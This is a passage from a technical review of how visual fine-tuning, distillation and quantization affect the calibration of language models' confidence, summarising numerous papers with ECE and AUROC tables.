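The module's results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, also suggest that it acts as a general correction. On 2,017 questions that came with pictures, LLaVA had an accuracy of 54.5% and an ECE of 0.305. Without the pictures, its accuracy was 48.6% and its ECE 0.377. With the module in place of every picture, they were 56.8% and 0.094. A stand-in for a missing picture shouldn't lead to much better calibration than the real picture, unless it also fixes something else.

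Kim and colleagues' best evidence that the module learned more than how to do one test is its performance on eight text tasks outside its training data. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 66.0%, and average ECE fell from 0.384 to 0.125. But two of the largest gains are suspicious. Accuracy went from 32.5% to 68.0% on judging grammaticality and from 34.0% to 66.0% on recognizing paraphrases. Both tasks have only two possible answers, and each pair of scores adds up to about 100%. A model that switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other would get such scores. On the other six tasks, average ECE still fell from 0.32 to 0.11, so there is real transfer. If LLaVA is strongly biased towards certain options in this set-up, that would also help explain why it did so much worse here than in the other studies.

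### Image questions before and after visual fine-tuning

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA before and after visual fine-tuning, and Qwen-VL against its chat version, on seven datasets of questions about images. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in 9, and the average fell from 0.127 to 0.104.

Confidence rose in all 21 cases. Whether this improved calibration depended on the model's initial calibration and on how much its accuracy also rose. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-13B answered 64% of the questions in MMBench, a general test of image understanding, correctly, with an average confidence of 42%. Afterwards it answered 74% correctly, with an average confidence of 84%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.235 to 0.101, but it went from underconfident to overconfident. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems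 with diagrams, average accuracy across the three models rose only from 25% to 26%, while confidence rose from 23% to 45%, and ECE increased for all three. The datasets were small samples, so individual differences may be noise, but the rise in confidence is too consistent to be noise.

The same training run could easily improve calibration on images and worsen it on text, because the baselines differ. The baseline for image questions is a language model with no training on pictures, so its accuracy has a lot of room to improve and it is often underconfident. The baseline for text questions is Vicuna, which already handles them. This difference doesn't explain why Kim's and Chen's teams got conflicting text-only results from the same two models on the same benchmarks. The larger text-only effect needs to be replicated with each model's own prompt format before anyone relies on it.

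### Repeated training

LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna are old models. More recent work on text-only performance mostly measures things other than calibration, though it suggests that the number of training runs matters.

In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and Vanschoren (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. After one run, they found no damage to abilities they hadn't trained, either on four public benchmarks or in free-form English. But after three runs in a row, perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times that of the original model. A tenfold rise means that the model gives the actual next token a tenth of its former probability, on geometric average. The model's probabilities had therefore changed drastically, though perplexity doesn't measure calibration.

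In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) continued training a small vision-language model on image data, and its average score on text-only benchmarks fell from 0.444 to 0.382. Restricting the data to language-heavy image tasks hardly helped. Using the original language model as a teacher brought the score back to 0.444, but it is an open question whether the model's confidence also recovered.

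### Stated confidence in newer models

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence in ten more recent models by giving them the same problems as images and as text, for example a function as a plot or as an equation. Nine had a higher ECE with images. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 0.431 and 0.200. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which can use images within its reasoning. Its ECE was 0.037 with images and 0.081 with text. In maths, where the gap was especially clear, the models did worse on images but often still stated high confidence, much as LLaVA stayed near-certain without its photographs.

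In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which models report almost 100% confidence that a picture contains an object that isn't there. They attribute this partly to the language model's expectations overriding weak visual evidence.

A model can have a low ECE without basing its confidence on the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe a picture, reason about it, answer, and then state its confidence. When they replaced the description with a different one, the confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases. They repeated the test on a version trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to state separate confidences for seeing and reasoning. That version's confidence hardly changed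 in 82% to 90% of cases, although an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way had a fairly low ECE of 0.081.

It could be reasonable for a model to ignore a swapped description, since it can still see the picture. Another result from Yang and colleagues is harder to justify. When they hid the model's entire response, including the answer, its stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Without seeing its answer, the model can only judge the question. Its confidence can then be well calibrated on average, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

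Other readouts aren't yet a safe alternative. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that none of the methods it tested reaches "deployable coverage", which roughly means that a system using them would have to withhold too many answers to keep errors acceptably rare.

### Speech and audio

There is less evidence on audio. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. On general audio questions, P(True) and measures based on the meaning of ten sampled answers usually distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than measures based on token probabilities. The advantage was less consistent on unanswerable questions and questions about sounds absent from the recording. Kuan and colleagues didn't test the underlying language models, so their results can't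 show what audio training changed.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) measures how far a speech model's output probabilities have moved from those of its original language model, and how far they differ between spoken and written versions of the same text. Together, these distances predict much of the loss in accuracy on spoken questions. The paper doesn't measure calibration, but the same design could do so with an answer key.

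The loss in accuracy varies widely between models. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports an average gap of 21.2 points between written and spoken questions for Qwen2-Audio-7B, but only 3.1 for the newer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. If an overconfident model is as sure of its answers to spoken questions as to written ones, its ECE would rise by about 0.21 with the first gap and 0.03 with the second.

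## Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually so that a small model can do some of a large model's work with less computation. This creates a problem that the other training steps don't, because the teacher's confidence reflects what the teacher knows, and the student usually knows less.

A student can learn to be overconfident from a perfectly calibrated teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 1,000 questions, says each time that it is 95% sure, and gets 950 right. The student then learns from these answers, including the "95%". The phrase is much easier to learn than the knowledge behind it, so on 1,000 new questions the student says 95% every time and gets only 500 right. Its ECE is 0.45, and it makes 500 high-confidence errors where the teacher made 50.

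### Four ways to distil

How far a student falls into this trap depends on what it copies.

In probability matching, the student learns to give each possible answer or next token the same probability as the teacher. This needn't make the student overconfident. Suppose the teacher gives 95% to option A on half the questions and 95% to option B on the other half, and the student can't tell the two halves apart. The usual loss is lowest when the student gives A the average of the teacher's probabilities, (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5. The student is then 50% confident and right half the time. This holds only if the teacher's probabilities are sound and the student hasn't memorized the training questions.

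Training on teacher text is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote, as with Olmo 3's worked examples. If those answers contain "I'm 95% sure", the student learns to write that sentence, and the example with 500 errors applies directly. Developers often also discard texts with a wrong final answer, so the student isn't trained on those failures.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own response, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each token of that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which are rare in the teacher's text.

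Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes the right answer, a worked solution or some feedback, while the student's contains only the question. This requires no larger model, but the teacher can be certain because of information that the student never has.

### Overconfident teachers

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested probability matching with a badly overconfident teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. The questions were five-option algebra problems from the AQuA-RAT dataset.

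Probe-KD trains the student to match a probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's answers. The method first saves the teacher's activations from all 28 layers and trains the probe to pick the right option from them.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 points |
| Student taught from the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe on the teacher | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
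| Student taught from the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

The probe gave the student better targets, but the student was less confident than the probe, which made it better calibrated. If it had been 52% confident, like the probe, it would have been overconfident by 23 points. We would expect this lower confidence if the student can't distinguish many of the questions and so averages over their targets.

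The result is also less useful than the 6-point gap suggests. Guessing gets 20% of these questions right, and the same student reached 29.3% when it learned from the answer key alone. A student that gave every answer a confidence of 35.5% would have the same small gap and no ability to rank its answers. (A probe can also supply targets for the very model it reads, by training that model to state the probe's confidence, which avoids the mismatch between teacher and student.)

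There is some evidence that a teacher's calibration matters for the student's accuracy as well. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled each of 17 image classifiers into the same small student. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, while the teachers' accuracy explained 68%. In tests of ordinary distillation with similar architectures, softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature raised students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1 point.

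A temperature softens all of a teacher's probabilities, even on examples it got right. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) change them more selectively. They train the teacher to stay uncertain on hard examples, and where its most probable answer is wrong, they move some of that probability to the right one. With their settings, a teacher that gave 80% to a wrong class and 10% to the right one would pass on 40% and 50%. Their main results measure the accuracy of students that are small text classifiers. The smaller student gained about a point on average over the next best method, and the larger one gained only 0.1.

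A teacher can also be less certain than its student. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) describes distilling a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model into a 3-billion-parameter one. The median improvement was 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, the student had often been more certain than the teacher before distillation, but ordinary training still made it imitate the teacher.

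Their remedy is to skip such updates when the teacher's predictions vary unusually much compared with their recent level and the student's don't. They measure this variation by running each model several times with random parts switched off. Skipping these updates protects the student's confident predictions, whether they are right or wrong. The experiments measured answer quality, so they can't show whether the protected predictions were more often right or wrong.

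In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) warns that distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration. As an alternative, Huang has the small model produce a set of probability distributions that contains the large model's distribution with a guaranteed high probability. The guarantee is relative to the large model, so if that model is overconfident, the set may be misleading too.

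### Does showing the teacher the answer cause overconfidence?

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that on-policy distillation systematically makes models overconfident. They study self-distillation in a model that ends each response with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The correct target for that number is the model's success rate on the question without help. They prove three propositions about what happens when a teacher with a hint supplies the target instead.

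The teacher's chance of success depends on the hint, so the student can't predict it from the question alone. The student's best estimate would be its own success rate.

A hint relevant to the solution makes the teacher more certain of what to write. A student that imitates the teacher has to become more certain too, without seeing the hint.

Developers choose hints that help, so the teacher succeeds more often on average than the student. A student that adopts the teacher's success rate as an estimate of its own will be too optimistic.

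The argument about helpful hints does most of the work. If the hints were a fair sample, a student that averaged the teacher's confidence over them would arrive at its own success rate, which is the calibrated value. The argument about certainty depends on the loss. These methods use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / t(token))

where p is the student's probability and t the teacher's. Suppose that, on questions the student can't tell apart, the hint points to answer A 70% of the time and to B otherwise, and the teacher gives 99% to whichever answer the hint favours. Ordinary probability matching would lead the student to give A about 70%. The reverse loss is lowest when the student's log-odds equal the average of the teacher's, which are 4.6 for A or 4.6 against it. The average is 0.7 × 4.6 − 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.84, or 86%. So this loss does sharpen the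 student's probabilities, though in this example it doesn't make the student certain.

Zhang and colleagues tested two self-distillation methods. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) shows the teacher an expert's demonstration, and SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) shows it one of the model's own successful attempts. The table gives average stated confidence, with the gap between confidence and accuracy in brackets.

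| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.90 (58.7 points) | 0.97 (48.1) | 0.94 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.97 (32.4) | 1.00 (32.0) | 0.97 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science questions | 0.83 (49.3) | 0.88 (43.0) | 0.95 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 0.91 (36.7) | 0.98 (30.5) | 0.99 (30.5) |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons, although they write that distillation widened it. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% after SDFT and to 81% after SDPO.

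The results support the weaker claim that distillation didn't make these models less confident. As in Xie and colleagues' test of reinforcement learning, the models started out with almost total confidence in everything, so their confidence had little room to rise. A model that starts out calibrated would be a much better test of the theory.

Distillation wasn't clearly worse than reinforcement learning either. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, and ECE was lower after SDPO than after GRPO in three of the four cases.

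One run does show serious damage. The paper measures ranking by how often a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. Average confidence was 0.996, so most pairs were probably ties. AUROC gives ties half credit, but even if every pair in which the right answer didn't get higher confidence was a tie, it would be only 0.54. This is very close to outcome B, in which the model gives every answer the same confidence. But the same measure improved in two of the four SDFT runs, so SDFT doesn't consistently damage ranking.

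The hint in the teacher's prompt may have contributed to the high confidence, because it included a confidence score close to 1.0 that the teacher could copy. A team could change that score without changing anything else about the training.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), the remedy in the same paper, replaces that number in the teacher's prompt, and the one in the student's attempt, with the student's own success rate. The student answers each training question several times without a hint, and an automatic checker marks the answers. If four out of eight are right, both numbers become 0.5. Distillation then goes ahead as usual, so the student still learns how to answer from the teacher, but it learns to state a confidence based on how often its own answers were right.

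In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary self-distillation and the second for CaOPD.

| Model, task and method | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer strictly more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.09 → 0.56 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
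| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.49 → 0.56 |

Calibration improved in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that the choice of target matters, whether or not the theory is correct.

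The models are still far from well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues highlight Qwen3-8B, whose average confidence on tool use after the SDFT version was within a point of its accuracy. Its ECE was still 0.228, so it must have been overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

CaOPD is also limited by its target, which is the success rate on a question, as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). Right and wrong attempts at the same question get the same target, so the method teaches a model to recognize hard questions but not to notice when a particular answer is wrong.

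The improvement partly carries over to other tasks. After training on tool use alone, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on science questions with CaOPD and 0.599 with ordinary SDFT. The original model's ECE on these questions was already 0.587, though Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.599 as a collapse. When they then trained the models on science, ECE was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 without it.

The method adds a moderate amount of computation to training, since eight attempts per question were enough in the paper's tests and SDPO generates several anyway. The finished model states its confidence in a single run, which takes less computation than estimating confidence from repeated samples. The need for a checker is harder to meet. For tasks without one, the paper proposes estimating the success rate from agreement between answers, but this would carry over any error that the model makes consistently.

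### A larger teacher and no hint

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared on-policy distillation with two other methods by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. The first copy imitated a 32-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, but only those with the right final answer. The second, trained by on-policy distillation, wrote its own solutions while the same teacher supplied token probabilities. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers.

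They first measured the model's confidence before it had written anything, by how concentrated its first-token probabilities were on a few options. They then checked how well this predicted whether the model's most common answer would be right. The table gives AUROC averaged over four maths tests, and separately for MATH500, the only one with more than 40 questions.

| Model | Average AUROC | AUROC on MATH500 |
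|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text | 0.526 | 0.580 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 |

Only on-policy distillation improved on the starting model's ranking. Training on text from the same teacher, on the same problems, made the ranking slightly worse.

The reinforcement learning model's AUROC of 0.255 on MATH500 is far worse than chance, because the model was consistently less confident at the start of problems that it went on to solve. Reversing the order of its scores would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's. Anyone who took high scores as a sign of success would be badly misled, but a team with a few hundred marked answers could discover the reversal and use it.

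The distilled model had the opposite problem. Its confidence was useful early in its solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems, but later in them it became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. This matters if a team uses confidence to choose between several solutions. Li and colleagues compared a vote among all of a model's solutions with a vote among the 10% with the highest confidence. Averaged over the four tests, filtering lowered the distilled model's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. The model trained on teacher text also lost about 5 points, while the reinforcement-learning model gained 5, reaching 62.8%.

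Using only the confidence from the first 60% of each solution brought the distilled model back up to 55.0%, still worse than a plain vote. A team would do better to use this model's confidence to decide which problems to attempt than to choose among finished solutions.

These results don't contradict *The Illusion of Certainty*, because the set-ups share little beyond the name "on-policy distillation". Li and colleagues' teacher was a larger model that received only the problem and the student's attempt, so it had more ability but no hint. Their models never stated a confidence, so there was no number for the student to copy. Their measure of concentration can rank answers, but it isn't a probability and so has no ECE. A model could therefore do well on their test while being very overconfident in what it says. An experiment that tested both kinds of confidence, each with and without a hint,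 would show which difference matters.

### Losing expressions of doubt

A model that reasons before answering often writes phrases like "wait" or "maybe" along the way. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can remove these phrases and make the model worse at maths.

The researchers first examined what a teacher model writes when it has a hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help to solve 100 problems it usually got wrong. They then counted how often it used ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

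| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the teacher was given the full solution, the number of doubt words in its responses fell by a factor of 21. Most of the drop came from the responses being seven times shorter, but doubt words also became three times rarer in the remaining text. The teacher expressed less doubt because it already had the solution.

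Training on responses written with the full solution in view sharply lowered the model's math scores. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, written either with the solution or without help. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it was trained on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% when it was trained on the aided ones. On the easier MATH500, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% with the unaided responses and to 65.5% with the aided ones. All the training answers were correct, so errors in the data can't explain the drop. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also cut the AIME 2024 score by about 40%.

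The aided responses also left out most of the reasoning, so this doesn't show that the missing doubt was to blame. To test whether it was, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten words. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does some harm. But a model often writes "wait" or "check" just before it finds a mistake, so the penalty probably also discouraged checking.

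Self-distillation had previously raised scores on chemistry questions while shortening the responses. Kim and colleagues think the variety of the problems explains the difference. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, which also appear in the test. Their maths set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems are not among them. When they varied the number of maths problems, models learned quickly from self-distillation with up to 128 problems, but with 512 it did worse than reinforcement learning. Variety matters because a model needs to be able to change course on unfamiliar problems, even if it can skip the hesitation on ones it has practised.

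This also bears on the dispute over overconfidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose so much, and their science questions come from the same collection as this chemistry set. On varied maths problems, SDPO can lower accuracy. If stated confidence also rises there, the gap will widen, as the theory predicts. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence, but results from distilling on a narrow set of tasks may not hold on a broad one.

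### Students that act as agents

The evidence is thinnest for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built on a core of 120 papers, define the quantity that a team would need to measure. Suppose a team has an estimator that watches a teacher agent at work and gives a calibrated probability that the run will succeed. The calibration-transfer gap is the estimator's worst error when it watches the student instead:

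gap = maximum over c of |share of the student's runs that succeed when the estimate is c − c|

The survey gives two reasons to expect a gap. The student's small departures from the teacher add up over a run, so the student ends up in situations where nobody has checked the estimator. The student is also less able than the teacher to recover from these situations, so the estimator will tend to be too optimistic.

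Small errors in per-step confidence can become large over a long task. If steps are independent, a teacher that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 36% of the time, while a student that gets each step right 90% of the time does so only 12% of the time. A per-step confidence of 95% would be only 5 points too high for the student, an error many teams would accept, but it implies about three times the student's real chance of completing the task without error. In real runs, errors are often correlated, so these figures are only a rough guide.

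Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that tests whether estimates of success are calibrated on a student agent's own runs. On-policy distillation might help, because the student trains in situations it creates itself, but that is also untested. CaOPD doesn't settle the question, because it gives one confidence estimate for a whole response, and Zhang and colleagues leave confidence for individual steps to future work. Until someone runs such a test, a team that replaces a large agent with a distilled one has no good basis for keeping the old agent's confidence thresholds.

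## Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. Accuracy usually falls by only a few points at 4 bits, and many teams treat the compressed model as interchangeable with the original, but its confidence can change more than its accuracy.

### From rounded weights to changed answers

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, use a version that splits the weights into groups of 64. With b bits, the permitted values in a group are multiples of

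step = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

If a group has only four weights (0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04), the step at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, and the weights round to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. With inputs of 1, 1, 2 and 3, the weighted sum falls from 0.73 to 0.60. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055 and the sum hardly changes.

Suppose this sum is the model's score for answer A, while B's score stays at 0.65. Before rounding, A leads by 0.08 and has a probability of 52%. After rounding, B leads by 0.05, so the model changes its answer. If B's score had been −1.27, the same rounding would only have cut A's lead from 2.00 to 1.87 and its probability from 88% to 87%.

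Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, state the general rule. The top two answers swap places if

change in the runner-up's score − change in the leader's score > the leader's original lead

If quantization changes every answer's score by less than half the gap between the top two, the top-scoring answer stays the same. Quantization should therefore mostly affect answers that were already low-confidence.

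Quantization can change many of a model's answers without much loss of accuracy, because a model that gives two options similar probabilities is often about as likely to be right with either. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice datasets and found that they gave a different answer to about 14% of questions after one kind of 4-bit quantization. The models' average accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 69.5%.

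### Confidence at 4 bits

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this. They quantized the BLOOM and OPT model families, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ, which rounds one layer at a time and uses sample text to limit the error. They then tested the models on six commonsense benchmarks.

Calibration error generally rose after quantization. For example, LLaMA-7B's error rose from 0.378 to 0.419 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. But the error fell by about 0.03 for the smallest BLOOM and OPT models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

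The main effect the paper reports, lower confidence in the right answer, is mostly a fall in accuracy. LLaMA-7B's average confidence in its chosen answer on HellaSwag was 96.8% before quantization and 96.5% after. When a model is this confident, the average probability it gives to the right answer is almost the same as its accuracy (56.8% and 56.9% before quantization). That probability fell to 53.7% after quantization, so accuracy probably fell by about 3 percentage points while the model stayed about as confident in its answers.

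Proskurina and colleagues also grouped the HellaSwag questions by the original model's confidence. The largest changes were in the low-confidence groups, as expected from the rule about leads. This is partly arithmetic, because raising a lead by 0.2 takes a probability from 50% to 55% but from 95% only to 96%. So the pattern doesn't show that rounding changes the scores themselves more on uncertain questions.

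Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found mostly minor changes in five newer models at 4 and 8 bits. The exceptions depended on both the model and the task. At 4 bits, average confidence fell by 13% for Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments and by 10% for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. Calibration tended to improve in Mistral-7B but stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models. Quantizing to 8 bits wasn't always safer than quantizing to 4, and Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on film reviews at 8 bits.

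Yang and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. Across 72 combinations of model and dataset, ECE was worse after 4-bit quantization in 58% to 74% of cases, depending on the method. They also report that quantization brings confidence in right and wrong answers closer together, but the effect is small. On the six multiple-choice datasets, the method that changed 14% of the answers reduced the gap in average confidence from 13.5 points to 12.5.

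In models that match pictures with text, the effect on calibration also depends on which part is quantized. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantizing the text part raised calibration error by 98%, while quantizing only the vision part was generally safer.

### Fewer than 4 bits

Khan and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, at five precisions. They asked 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

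| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49% | 68% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| | 8 | 49% | 67% | 0.183 | 0.68 |
| | 6 | 51% | 68% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| | 4 | 35% | 68% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| | 3 | 25% | 77% | 0.514 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67% | 91% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| | 8 | 67% | 91% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| | 6 | 68% | 93% | 0.242 | 0.78 |
| | 4 | 62% | 90% | 0.284 | 0.75 |
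| | 3 | 27% | 62% | 0.351 | 0.50 |

Quantizing the models to as few as 6 bits has almost no effect. At 4 bits, the larger model gets slightly worse on every measure, while the smaller one loses most of its ability to rank its answers. At 3 bits, both models are close to guessing, yet the smaller one is more confident than it was at 16 bits.

Quantization to 4 bits also made answers more sensitive to the order of the options on questions where one option had a clear lead. On the questions where the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B had its widest leads, reordering the options almost never changed its answer. On the same questions, the 4-bit version gave different answers in 51% of pairs of orders. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 2% at 16 bits to 17% at 4 bits.

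A likely reason is that the rounding errors don't cancel out. The 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B chose the letter A 78% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. If rounding raises A's score on nearly every question, the model can choose A even when another option had a wide lead before rounding, and its confidence then partly reflects its preference for the letter. Averaging the probabilities over four orderings, with each option appearing once under each letter, reduced this model's ECE from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. This requires running the model four times per question.

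These figures come from the crudest rounding method and very small models, so they are a poor guide to how a good 3-bit method affects a large model. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested more sophisticated methods at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy at judging simple statements true or false fell from 98.0% to 97.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 97.2% to 85.1% with one variant and to 68.5% with another. Using probes, they also found that quantized models still represent the truth internally when a prompt tells them to lie. But they measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't establish that a 2-bit model is still right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

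### Deciding when not to answer

A slightly worse confidence ranking can matter a lot to a system that answers only when it is confident enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system for ARC-Challenge science questions. The researchers set a confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, and refitted it at each precision.

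| Model | Accuracy on all questions, 16 → 4 bits | Share answered, 16 → 4 bits | Error rate among answers, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 85% → 76% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 70% → 62% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29% → 6% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit, but the systems answered fewer questions. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell by less than 4 points, but it answered four fifths fewer questions. A team that looked only at accuracy would miss that drop. The model was already close to failing at 16 bits, because it got 22% of all questions wrong and the threshold had to exclude most of those errors.

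Yang and colleagues tested a different decision, whether a question in the SQuAD2 reading test can be answered from its passage. After GPTQ with Wikipedia text as the calibration sample, models reversed this decision on 26% of questions on average. They reversed it on 15% when three quarters of the sample consisted of questions on which the original model was nearly tied between answerable and unanswerable.

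Llama-3.2-1B distorts these averages. Without it, the 15% drops to 6%, which implies that the model reversed about three quarters of its decisions. Any team's model could be an outlier like this, so an average over other models gives a team little reassurance about its own.

No sample text is best in every case either. The sample that worked best on SQuAD2 preserved fewer answers on the six multiple-choice datasets than a random sample of task questions did. With AWQ, another quantization method, plain Wikipedia text gave a lower ECE on SQuAD2.

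Correcting a model's confidence after quantization solves only part of the problem. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects it with a soft prompt, a set of trained vectors added to the input. Yang and colleagues used temperature scaling, fitted separately for each model and dataset. On three datasets including SQuAD2, it brought the quantized models' average ECE about 0.1 below that of the uncorrected originals. But temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so it did not restore any of the decisions that quantization had reversed.

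### Stated confidence

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured the effect of 4-bit quantization on the confidence that Qwen2-VL-2B writes out. The model had to identify the food in 100 photographs, both clean and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage, such as blur or glare.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| Replies with a usable confidence number | 99% | 64% |
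| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The quantized model often wrote only the name of the dish, without the number. The AUROC of stated confidence rose slightly, but this isn't good evidence of improvement because the 4-bit figure covers only the replies that included a number.

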